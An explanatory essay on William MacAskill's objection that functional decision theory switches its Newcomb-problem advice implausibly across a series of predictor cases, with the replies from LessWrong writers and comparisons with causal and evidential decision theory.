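# MacAskill's objection that functional decision theory has implausible discontinuities

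## What does functional decision theory say, and what did MacAskill object to?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected that FDT has implausible discontinuities. He argued that in a series of cases, each differing only slightly from the last in how somebody predicts your choice, FDT must at some point switch from recommending one act to recommending the opposite. He found it hard to believe that so small a change could alter what you ought to do.

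### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Every case in MacAskill's series is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would two-box.

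Whatever the predictor did, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet nearly all one-boxers leave with $1 million, and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the problem mainly to the correlation between an inferior act and a good state that the act does nothing to cause.

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, has the same structure. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. You must decide whether to smoke without being able to find out whether you have the lesion.

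In both cases, something you can no longer influence determines whether you get the million, and you then decide whether to take a sure thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want to one-box and smoke.

### Three rules for expected utility

The two older theories in this dispute are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). On both of them, and on FDT, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility. You list the possible states of the world, weight the utility of the outcome in each state by a probability, and add up the results. The theories disagree only about which probability to use. Write A for an act, S for a state, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A when S holds. With MacAskill's symbols for the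 three probabilities, and summing over all states S, the rules are:

- EDT: U(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S ∖ A) × u(A, S)
- FDT: U(A) = Σ P(S † A) × u(A, S)

The first probability is the ordinary conditional probability of S given that you do A. The second is the causal probability that S would obtain if you did A, holding fixed everything that A doesn't causally affect. The third is the probability that S would obtain if the algorithm you are running were to output A in this situation. "Algorithm" here means whatever procedure takes you from your beliefs and goals to an act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize the difference between CDT and FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

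In Newcomb's problem, under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, your act cannot change your probability p that the opaque box is full, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. FDT gives the same two figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor has a model of your reasoning, so if your algorithm had a different output, her model would very probably have had a different output too.

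In the lesion case, EDT assigns the same values as in the previous case, $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking, at least if the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion. It therefore recommends refraining. CDT again recommends taking the sure $1,000, which here means smoking. FDT now gives the same recommendation as CDT, because a different output from your algorithm would not change the chance of cancer.

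| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One-box | Refrain |
| CDT | Two-box | Smoke |
| FDT | One-box, if the predictor simulates you | Smoke |

The EDT row describes standard EDT. Some of its defenders argue that once you notice your own craving, smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you have the lesion. A version of EDT built on that idea recommends smoking and two-boxing.

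Yudkowsky and Soares themselves have doubts about the lesion case. The lesion works by giving you a taste for smoking, so to formalize the problem they had to imagine an agent who does not know her own desires, and so does not know which of two algorithms she is running. Smoking is still the better choice, by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion. But they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They mainly object that the case is unfair to EDT, which does little to answer MacAskill, who would still require FDT to classify processes that resemble the lesion.

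### Subjunctive dependence

FDT's split verdict rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. A fact therefore depends subjunctively on an agent's decision when it would be different if her algorithm gave a different output.

Their illustration is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, and it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. A predictor who models you accurately is like the second calculator. Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something different if the display had been different.

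Mere statistical correlation is different. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Swapping the Paris calculator for a green one would do nothing to the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lesion as a case of mere statistical correlation.

The example is perhaps too easy. Two pink calculators match by accident, whereas the lesion reliably links smoking and cancer by causing both. For FDT, that link must be "merely statistical" because nothing on the path from lesion to cancer would change with the output of your algorithm, not because the link is a matter of luck.

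The line also doesn't simply divide predictors from diseases. Levinstein and Soares describe a Newcomb problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will two-box, because her eyes would be blue whatever her algorithm's output. In another case, Death finds his victims by looking them up in an appointment book. He knows nothing about how they reason, but if the book is reliable, Levinstein and Soares count its entries as depending on the victim's algorithm. They concede that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

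Without some such distinction, FDT would give the same advice as either EDT or CDT in these two problems. If it counted every correlation between your act and the world, it would recommend not smoking, as EDT does, and if it counted only the act's effects, it would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. To recommend both one-boxing and smoking, FDT needs a relation that holds between you and the predictor but not between you and the cancer. The formal models in *Functional Decision Theory* show this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares can turn the EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the lesion case just by renaming the variables, and they can do the same for the CDT agent. They have to redraw the FDT agent's diagram, because an arrow runs from her algorithm to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none runs from it to the cancer in the lesion case.

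They also argue that the two problems differ. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the prediction, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads. This seems right, and it gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to think the problems are not exactly alike. However, it doesn't show how to classify the cases in between.

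FDT is least developed in its account of what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output. FDT treats an algorithm as a mathematical function, so if it gives "one-box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily. Asking what would happen if it gave "two-box" is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to answer them, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". They also think that FDT's biggest unsolved problem may be how an agent could learn from evidence which things depend subjunctively on which. In their own examples, they supply the diagram of these dependencies without deriving it.

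Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty with counterpossibles technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a journal, was less optimistic. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he pointed out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If counterpossibles work the same way, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, takes a middle position. He argues that most people do not know which algorithm they run, so they can instead ask what would happen if their algorithm, whatever it is, recommended two-boxing, which is possible. Where an agent does know her algorithm,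 as an artificial agent with access to its own source code might, he thinks the problem is solvable but not yet solved. Even on Kocurek's view, someone still has to say which facts would change along with the output, and people will disagree about that when the predictor is a borderline case.

### MacAskill's essay

MacAskill posted his critique on September 13, 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum where many readers take FDT seriously. Most academic decision theorists did not, and they had written little about it in public. He wrote the essay after Carl Shulman suggested a way to explore the disagreement without taking much of anyone's time. MacAskill described himself as not much of a decision theorist, apologised that the piece was "sloppier" than a philosophy paper and short of references, and warned that he would probably not have time to answer comments. He also asked readers to see the essay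 as a mark of respect for the people who had developed FDT. Its informality makes the discontinuity objection less precise, because he never defines "discontinuity" and moves freely between a switch in FDT's advice and a "sharp jump".

MacAskill had five main objections. The first is that FDT sometimes recommends an act that you know for certain is worse than another. In his example, Bomb, you choose between a left box, which is free, and a right box, which costs $100. A predictor who is almost always right has left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box, and so put a bomb in the left one. FDT recommends the left box even though you know that you will burn to death, because if your algorithm's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

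MacAskill's second complaint is that FDT two-boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like your algorithm, for instance by asking whether you are Scottish or English. The third, which he introduces as a related problem, is the discontinuity objection that FDT treats predictions very differently from statistical regularities, even though there is no sharp line between them. Fourth, he holds that no objective fact settles which algorithm a physical process is running, so FDT's advice is indeterminate even when the predictor simulates you. He tries to show this with two calculators that differ only in their use of the minus sign. Finally, he finds the claim that FDT agents get the most utility too vague to assess, and implausible on any precise reading. He would rather keep CDT for judging acts and ask separately what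 sort of person it is best to be.

MacAskill thought the first objection defeats any form of FDT, because he took it as a basic constraint on a decision theory that you should choose the best outcome when you know what each act will bring. The second, third and fourth objections all concern when one process depends subjunctively on another, and he allowed that a version of FDT might overcome some of them "with very major work". Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who had commented on a draft of the essay, agreed in a reply beneath it that specifying the counterfactuals is a serious difficulty, but denied that only FDT faces it. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if the physical world went differently must eventually face the same kind of question.

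## How does the argument from a series of cases work, and does FDT switch where MacAskill says?

MacAskill describes two series of cases. Both begin with a case that has no predictor. Instead, a physical process S, which works like the smoking lesion, tends to make people one-box and also determines whether there is money in the opaque box. Suppose that half of all people have S, that 99% of people with S one-box, and that 99% of people without it two-box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if you have S and nothing if you don't. Nearly all one-boxers then get rich, as they do with the usual predictor. But FDT recommends two-boxing, because your algorithm's output would make no difference to whether you have S. If p is your probability of having S, FDT values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more.

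### Two ways to turn a lesion into a predictor

In the first version of the argument, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, S stays the same but now affects the money through another agent, who looks at S and fills the box if she sees that S will make you a one-boxer. MacAskill supposes that a defender of FDT "will presumably want to say" that you should now one-box, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds this arbitrary, since S still determines everything and its influence merely passes through someone else. He then imagines agents of varying sophistication in that role, including one who has no idea what her actions imply and one who partly understands. At some level of sophistication, he argues, the agent no longer merely passes on S's influence but starts to instantiate the right sort of algorithm, and FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing.

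In the second version, there is no go-between, and S itself gradually becomes more complicated and "agent-y" until it resembles a predictor. FDT's advice must again change at some point. MacAskill doesn't say which features of S are changing. A process could come to resemble an agent by acquiring a memory, goals, or a model of you, and FDT gives no reason to treat these alike.

### The premises

Both versions have four premises:

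1. FDT recommends two-boxing in the first case, where S alone determines whether the box is full.
2. FDT recommends one-boxing in the last case, where a true predictor determines it.
3. Each case differs from the one before only by a tiny physical change.
4. No tiny physical change can alter whether you ought to one-box or two-box.

If FDT gives a definite answer in every case, two neighbouring cases in the series must get different answers. Those cases are physically almost identical, so the same act ought to be right in both, and FDT must be wrong about one of them.

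The assumption that FDT always gives a definite answer is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's next objection, that no objective fact settles which algorithm a physical process is running. If he is right about that, FDT may give no answer for a range of cases in the middle of the series, and then its advice doesn't switch at any exact point. He could fairly say that giving no answer is no better than switching abruptly, but that would be a different objection from the one about discontinuity.

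The argument doesn't apply to CDT or standard EDT because neither changes its recommendation across the series. CDT always recommends two-boxing because your act never affects the money. EDT always recommends one-boxing, provided your choice and the money remain as strongly correlated as they were at the start. Only a theory that treats lesions and predictors differently, as FDT does, can change its recommendation along the series.

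FDT's defenders generally accept that it two-boxes when S alone fills the box. Some, including Demski, reject the premise that a tiny change can't matter, arguing that every theory that compares options has thresholds. A separate reply is that MacAskill puts the switch in the wrong place, because in his first version FDT never recommends one-boxing.

### Does the go-between make a difference?

Vaniver replied in a 2019 comment on the essay that FDT would recommend one-boxing only if the agent thought that S was "logically downstream of its decision". In the simplest diagram Vaniver could draw, S was upstream of the decision. Vaniver worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's research on FDT.

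To calculate expected utility, Yudkowsky and Soares set the output of the agent's algorithm by hand, recalculate whatever can be reached by following the arrows out of it, and leave everything else unchanged. In MacAskill's first version, one path runs from S to your choice and another runs from S through the go-between to the money. No arrow leads from your algorithm's output back to S. Setting the output to "two-box" therefore changes what you do, but the go-between still sees the same S and does the same thing with the money. You gain $1,000 by two-boxing whether or not the go-between is there.

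Heighn, who has defended FDT against MacAskill on LessWrong since 2021, wrote in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023) that MacAskill's section on discontinuities "fundamentally misrepresents FDT". The critical factor is subjunctive dependence, not whether an agent is making predictions, so FDT recommends two-boxing throughout the first version, however well the go-between understands her role.

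This seems to be a correct account of FDT. The two calculators show subjunctive dependence, although neither is an agent. The predictor who looks only at eye colour is an agent, but her prediction doesn't depend on your algorithm. So an agent in the middle is neither necessary nor sufficient for subjunctive dependence.

MacAskill's reading is understandable, though. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast "predictor-like things" with "lesion-like things", and they explain why FDT smokes by saying that the cancer "is not evaluating the agent's future decisions". A reader could easily conclude that FDT's choice depends on whether something is evaluating the agent's decisions.

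Some ways of making FDT precise would also bring back the switch MacAskill describes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, considers a version that counts only correlations between your algorithm's output and the outputs of other algorithms. It recommends smoking in the ordinary lesion case. Suppose instead that the lesion does no harm by itself, but an algorithm checks whether you have it and, if you do, damages your health and makes you likelier to smoke. This version of FDT would then tell you not to smoke, merely because the lesion now leads to harm through an algorithm. Defenders of FDT therefore have good reason not to define dependence this way.

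### The exchange between omnizoid and Heighn

Heighn's 2023 post opened a debate with omnizoid, another LessWrong writer, who had called FDT crazy. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), omnizoid replied that MacAskill's first version does involve subjunctive dependence, because the go-between's report depends on whether the lesion will lead you to one-box. If FDT nevertheless treats her differently from an ordinary predictor, its advice depends on the precise causal mechanism that fills the box, which omnizoid found implausible.

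Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, answered that this was "just a correlation". The go-between makes her prediction by looking at S, and MacAskill stipulates that S produces only a statistical regularity and is not a predictor. The case is therefore another version of the smoking lesion, in which FDT recommends smoking.

The next reply was omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, in which the go-between "looks at the brain" and fills the box only if the brain is likely to produce one-boxing. Here omnizoid argued that it is "flatly irrelevant" whether she runs your algorithm or relies on something else that predicts its result, because the payouts and your odds of affecting them are the same either way.

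Having the go-between look at your brain changes MacAskill's example. A commenter beneath omnizoid's post objected that MacAskill's go-between observes only S, which doesn't depend on your decision procedure. If S did depend on it, the commenter added, introducing the go-between would still make no difference, because FDT would already recommend one-boxing without her.

MacAskill's wording gives omnizoid some support. The go-between has to see that S "will cause decision-maker X to be a one-boxer". If S has that effect on 99% of the people who have it, she can test for S. But if she has to work out how S will affect you in particular, she needs some model of how you make decisions.

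The claim that the mechanism is irrelevant could be true even if the go-between looked only at S. But it relies on a causal idea of what you can affect, by which you have no chance of affecting the money in either case, so CDT recommends two-boxing in both. Under FDT, your chance of affecting the money differs between the cases, because only a go-between who runs your algorithm would have acted differently if the algorithm's output had been different. This is the old disagreement between CDT and FDT, and it doesn't show that FDT's advice switches when an agent appears.

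Heighn ended with a dilemma. If the go-between reads only S, nothing she does depends on your decision, and FDT recommends two-boxing, just as it did without her. If she can somehow infer your decision procedure from S and run it, there is subjunctive dependence, but the case has become Newcomb's problem and FDT recommends one-boxing for the usual reason. Heighn thought the second possibility "pretty absurd" but was willing to grant it. A critic might object to giving subjunctive dependence so much weight, but Heighn thought that calling the result an implausible discontinuity added nothing.

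The dilemma answers MacAskill's first version as he wrote it. His go-betweens differ in how well they understand what they are doing, but even perfect understanding doesn't change what a go-between looks at if she looks only at S. However, Heighn considers only a go-between who knows nothing of your decision procedure and one who can run all of it, and leaves out someone who could reproduce only part of it, such as a third.

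### Rebuilding the series around similarity

MacAskill could repair his argument by using a series of cases that varies how closely the prediction process resembles your algorithm, instead of how much it resembles an agent. His second version may already do this, if S comes to resemble a predictor by gradually forming a model of you.

Suppose that in every case the same woman fills the opaque box if she predicts that you will one-box. She always understands exactly what she is doing, and she is always right 99% of the time. Only her method changes:

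1. *Reading S.* She tests you for S and predicts that you will one-box if you have it.
2. *Reading your record.* She also looks up what you chose in similar problems in the past, and predicts from the two together.
3. *A rough model.* She lists a few considerations that move you, such as your dislike of leaving money on the table, gives each a weight, and adds them up.
4. *A detailed model.* She works through nearly all the arguments that you would consider, in the same order, but approximates some steps and leaves out a few.
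5. *A full simulation.* She runs your algorithm on the same information that you will have. Her only errors come from occasional faults in the machine.

She could move from each method to the next in steps as small as you like, adding one past choice, one consideration or one line of reasoning at a time. Heighn's reply no longer helps, because a competent agent makes the prediction in every case. Heighn must also accept FDT's advice in the first and last cases, because reading S and running your whole procedure are the two halves of the dilemma. FDT recommends two-boxing in the first and one-boxing in the last, so if it always gives definite advice, it must switch somewhere between them.

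It is hard to say where in the series FDT switches. MacAskill lists your past behaviour among the things a predictor could use without running anything like your algorithm, which suggests that FDT would still recommend two-boxing when the predictor relies on your record. But your earlier choices may have come from the same algorithm. If you once faced this exact problem with the same information, the function and its input were the same, so a different output now would mean a different output then. If the earlier problems were only similar, someone would have to specify how far a change in one output carries over to another.

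The rough model is no easier to classify. Her weighted list might match your choices 99% of the time without sharing a single step of your reasoning. One person could call it a crude version of your algorithm, and another could call it a very good correlate, like S. They might agree about every physical detail of her method and still disagree about whether to draw an arrow from your algorithm to her prediction. Vaniver said that the only difficulty for FDT is turning an English description into the diagram, and FDT's advice in this case depends on that step.

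FDT needs to recommend one-boxing by the time the predictor has the detailed model, because the predictor in the standard problem has roughly that kind of model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the standard predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function" but has an accurate mental representation of it. They write that when a predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". If FDT required a full simulation, it would recommend two-boxing in the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for it. Bentham's Bulldog makes the stronger claim that FDT gives no answer unless the simulation is exact.

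Subjunctive dependence holds when two systems compute the same function, but a model that reproduces most of your reasoning computes a function that is only somewhat like yours. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether such a model counts. A defender can stipulate that some degree of likeness is enough, but would then have to explain why slightly less is not.

If the arrow from your algorithm to the prediction must be either wholly present or wholly absent, adding one more consideration to the predictor's model could change FDT's comparison of one-boxing and two-boxing by $980,000, even though her predictions had become no more accurate. Without the arrow, FDT values one-boxing at $1,000 less than two-boxing. With it, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. FDT's defenders can avoid this jump if the link can start weak and grow stronger as the model improves,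 as the phrase "weakened, but not eliminated" suggests. The advice of a modified theory in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) depends instead on whether your decision process matches the predictor's in a way you can exploit, and it can switch more than once.

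## Is it a fault in a decision theory if its advice changes suddenly?

Several people who commented on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019 saw nothing implausible in a tiny change altering what you ought to do. Demski wrote that the objection puzzled him. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has 1, you should choose the second, but a very small change could make the first one better. Demski asked whether MacAskill would therefore find an implausible discontinuity in all of expected utility theory.

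Vaniver gave two everyday examples. In the first, you are choosing between two hotels, and the more expensive one keeps lowering its price by amounts too small to notice. At some point you should switch to it. In the second, the probability of some misfortune rises smoothly, and at some point you should start buying insurance against it.

Another commenter applied the same idea to the two problems that FDT treats differently. Let p be the probability that you face a smoking lesion rather than a Newcomb problem. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of one-boxing falls and that of two-boxing rises, so the best act must change at some value of p.

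These replies refute MacAskill's premise, as he worded it, that no tiny physical change could affect whether you ought to one-box or two-box. Even CDT violates it. Demski imagined a coin that determines which of two causal structures you are in. Suppose the coin is biased. If it lands heads, somebody watches what you take, then fills the opaque box if you took only that one. If it lands tails, somebody has already filled the box or left it empty. CDT recommends two-boxing when heads is almost impossible and one-boxing when heads is likely enough, so bending the coin very slightly could change its advice.

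### How much changes at the switch

None of these commenters worked out how much better one act is than the other near the switch, but the sums are short. Suppose that with probability q the prediction follows your algorithm's output, whatever that output is. Otherwise something unconnected with your output has settled the prediction, and the opaque box is full with probability r. FDT then assigns these values:

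- One-boxing: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000,000 × r(1 − q)
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × r(1 − q)

The terms containing r cancel, so one-boxing is better by $1,000,000q − $1,000. FDT's advice switches at q = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. At q = 0.0009 two-boxing is better by $100, and at q = 0.0011 one-boxing is better by $100. If you mistake one of these values for the other, you make the wrong choice, but you lose only $100 in expectation in a problem with $1,000,000 at stake.

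Suppose an insurance policy costs $100 and covers a loss of $10,000. If you care only about expected money, you should buy it once the probability of the loss exceeds 1%. At 1.01%, buying it is better by $1. The advice changes abruptly at 1%, but the difference in expected value between buying and not buying changes gradually and is zero at that point.

If dependence is all or nothing, however, q can only be 0 or 1, so the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to +$999,000. With a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, it jumps to +$979,000, as in the series built around similarity. Because the value now jumps along with the advice, a slight misjudgment about whether the predictor's model counts as your algorithm could lead you to give up $979,000, by FDT's own calculation.

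Some writing by FDT's defenders suggests that dependence is all or nothing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that several implementations of one mathematical function have identical results, even in counterfactual cases, which is naturally read as a condition that a process either meets or fails. Vaniver likewise wrote that either you are convinced the predictor uses features you can control, and you one-box, or you are convinced she uses features you can't, and you two-box.

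The example with p does not remove the jump in MacAskill's series. With a perfect predictor, FDT's values change smoothly as p changes, and its advice switches at p = 0.999. But p measures your uncertainty about which of two clearly defined problems you face, whereas in MacAskill's series you can know every physical detail of your case. You might be unsure how to classify it, but the correct classification, if there is one, still changes abruptly somewhere in the series.

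The commenters therefore answered an objection to switches in advice. MacAskill could restate his premise in terms of jumps in value, and say that no tiny physical change should make one-boxing nearly a million dollars better than it was. He may have meant something like this all along, since he asked why an agent's involvement should make so big a difference.

### Jumps in value under CDT and EDT

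CDT violates the restated premise too. In one case, a machine watches which boxes you take and, a moment later, puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you took only that one. It misreads your choice 1% of the time. Your act causes the money to appear, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. In a second case, the machine scans your brain just before you choose and immediately fills the box if it predicts that you will take only that one. It is also wrong 1% of the time. Under CDT, one-boxing is now worth $1,000 less than two-boxing, because your act comes too late to affect the money.

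An engineer could turn the first machine into the second by moving the reading earlier, one microsecond at a time. Suppose the error rate stays at 1% throughout. When the reading moves from just after your choice to just before it, CDT's comparison of the two acts changes by $980,000. FDT's comparison changes by the same amount when an arrow appears between your algorithm and the prediction.

Demski asked whether we couldn't equally "boggle" at a tiny physical change that makes a large difference to the causal structure. The two machines are a better example of this than his own, a small adjustment to a coin. The coin doesn't quite support his point, because CDT's values change only slightly when the coin's bias does.

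EDT does not have this kind of jump. If the predictor is right with probability a, whichever act you choose, EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000(2a − 1) − $1,000 more than two-boxing. Its advice switches at a = 0.5005, where it values the two acts equally. The two machines are equally accurate, so EDT assigns the same values in both cases. EDT has a different difficulty, unrelated to how the prediction is made. When you are certain which act you will perform, probabilities conditional on the impossible act are undefined. Demski pointed out that this could trouble a computer program able to prove too much about its own behaviour.

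| Theory | Advantage of one-boxing | Where the advice switches | What can make the value jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | $1,000,000c − $1,000, where c is the probability that your act determines whether the box is full | c = 0.001 | Moving the reading from after your choice to before it |
| EDT | $1,000,000(2a − 1) − $1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy | a = 0.5005 | Nothing about the method, if accuracy stays the same |
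| FDT | $1,000,000q − $1,000, where q is the probability that the prediction follows your output | q = 0.001 | A slightly better model of you, if dependence is all or nothing |

This comparison is awkward for MacAskill, who would rather keep CDT as the theory of which acts are right. It is also awkward for Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks CDT is probably correct and objects that FDT's advice depends on which of two perfectly correlated processes makes the prediction. CDT treats all predictors alike, so the objection as worded doesn't apply to it. But CDT's advice does depend on whether a perfect predictor or a perfect observer fills the box, even though the two would always do the same thing with the money.

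### Is the causal line any better?

A defender of CDT can reply that a jump is acceptable if it comes at a clear and important line, and that the line between causing something and not causing it is both. There is a good case that it is clear. An experimenter could override your choice at the last instant with a random device and see what happens to the money. The machine that watches you would follow the device's choice, but the machine that scanned your brain would not. No similar experiment could change the output of your algorithm everywhere at once. If the experimenter made one calculator display a wrong sum, a calculator on the other side of the world would still display the right one.

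Demski thought that the two theories were closer than this suggests. He noted that CDT also starts from a given description of a problem's causal structure and leaves open how the agent is to discover it. He allowed that people might find a method for learning causes much more plausible than one for learning what depends on an algorithm. But he imagined a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The robot would see the simulation match every move it made. Demski suggested that it might more easily conclude that it controlled the simulation than that the two were running on separate computers with no causal link. An outside experimenter could discover that there was no link by changing only one player's move, but the robot could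 not, at least if the simulation had all the same information, because the simulation would decide to run the same test.

This shows that an agent may have trouble telling where the causal line falls, but not that the line itself is unclear. Demski made the more ambitious argument that CDT needs counterpossibles too, because physics is mathematics. Another commenter objected that you can describe the physical world as a system whose state changes over time, and then ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. Such a change might break a physical law, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and wrote that he no longer endorsed his argument.

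Schwarz, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, also denies that CDT needs impossible scenarios. When you consider what would happen if you one-boxed, he argues, you imagine your decision function producing one-boxing, not producing two-boxing while your body one-boxes. If he is right, CDT can determine where its advice changes without solving the problem of counterpossibles, whereas FDT cannot.

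In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz reports a 1992 argument by Price against drawing the causal line where CDT needs it. Price argued that if you believe the contents of the opaque box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally, even though the problem stipulates otherwise. On that view, there is no causal line between the two machines. Most causal decision theorists would reject this, since it removes their reason for two-boxing.

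The causal line still seems clearer than FDT's, but that doesn't make it more important. A causal decision theorist cares whether taking the box puts money in it, while a defender of FDT cares whether a different output from your algorithm would have put money in it. Each can explain why her line matters, but neither explanation will persuade someone who started on the other side of Newcomb's problem. A clearer line also doesn't make the jump smaller, and if anything makes it more definite. This supports Demski's suspicion that what MacAskill finds implausible about FDT "has nothing to do with discontinuity".

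### Three demands for continuity

It is unreasonable to require a decision theory to be continuous in the sense that its recommended act never switches along a gradual series of cases. With only two acts available, any switch is sudden, so a theory that never switched would have to recommend the same act in every case that a gradual series could reach. Suppose that the prize in the opaque box shrinks from $1,000,000 to one cent, a cent at a time. Any sensible theory will eventually recommend taking both boxes. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, even EDT does so once the prize falls below about $1,020.

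A more reasonable demand is that small changes in probabilities and payoffs should only slightly change how good each act is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from a set of axioms, one of which expresses a similar idea. If you prefer A to B and B to C, then there must be some lottery between A and C that you find just as good as B. One commenter described a button that pays you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death, and guessed that most people would not press it. You would violate the axiom if you wanted the $100 but refused to press the button no matter how small the chance of death was. It would be hard to live that way, since people accept small risks of death for trivial gains whenever they cross a road to buy a coffee.

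Berge's maximum theorem shows why this demand is compatible with sudden switches in advice. Suppose there are finitely many acts, the same acts are always available, and the value of each varies continuously with some quantity, such as q. Then the value of the best act also varies continuously, and wherever one act replaces another as the best, the two are tied. If you plot the value of each act against q as an unbroken line, one line can overtake another only where they meet, so the highest value never jumps.

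CDT, EDT and FDT all satisfy the demand about probabilities and payoffs, because each multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results. FDT satisfies it even if dependence is all or nothing. Its jump comes earlier, when someone turns a physical description of the predictor into a probability that the box would be full if your algorithm's output were "one-box".

MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the premise that a small physical change to a case should make only a small change in how much better one act is than the other. This is not true in general. Moving a wire by a millimetre can complete the circuit in a bomb, and changing one digit on a lottery ticket can make it the winning one. In both examples, though, the small change greatly affects what you will get. MacAskill could limit the premise to changes that affect neither the payoffs nor the strength of the correlation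 between your choice and the money.

EDT satisfies this limited demand by ignoring how the correlation arises. A theory that takes the mechanism into account can satisfy it only if the mechanism comes to matter gradually. CDT fails it in the case of the two machines, so anyone who accepts CDT must think the demand too strict. A causal decision theorist could ask instead that whenever a small physical change makes a large difference in value, the theory's defenders can identify something important that has changed. Defenders of CDT can answer that your act no longer affects the money. Defenders of FDT can give a similar answer about a predictor who stops testing for S and starts running your whole algorithm. They would find it much harder to give one about two predictors whose equally accurate models of you differ by a single consideration, when FDT counts only one of the models as depending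 on you.

### Vagueness and the sorites paradox

MacAskill's argument resembles the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if you remove one grain at a time and accept this at every step, you must conclude that a single grain is a heap. In the series of predictors, two-boxing is right by FDT's standards when the predictor only tests for S. If adding one more detail to her method never makes a difference, two-boxing must still be right when she runs a full simulation.

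Reasoning of this form would rule out almost every ordinary concept, including being tall, bald or asleep, so a series of small steps can't show by itself that subjunctive dependence is an illusion. But people can accept a vague word when little depends on the borderline cases, or when they can agree on a convention, as they do with the voting age. FDT, however, claims to tell you which act is rational, and if it relied on a convention, you could make one-boxing rational by adopting a different one.

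Some philosophers think a vague concept always has an exact boundary, though nobody can know where it is. If subjunctive dependence were like this, the jump in value would be real, but you could be uncertain about where it occurs. For a 99% accurate predictor, the expected advantage of one-boxing would be $980,000 times your probability that the dependence exists, minus $1,000, so you should one-box if that probability exceeded 1 in 980. Your estimate of the advantage could change smoothly as that probability changed, even though the actual value jumped.

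Others think there is no fact about whether a borderline case falls under the concept. FDT would then have no definite verdict on some predictors. Bentham's Bulldog makes this sort of complaint about a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is similar but not identical to you. You can estimate how likely the twin is to cooperate if you do, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there could be a single precise fact, beyond such probabilities, about how closely your two algorithms are linked.

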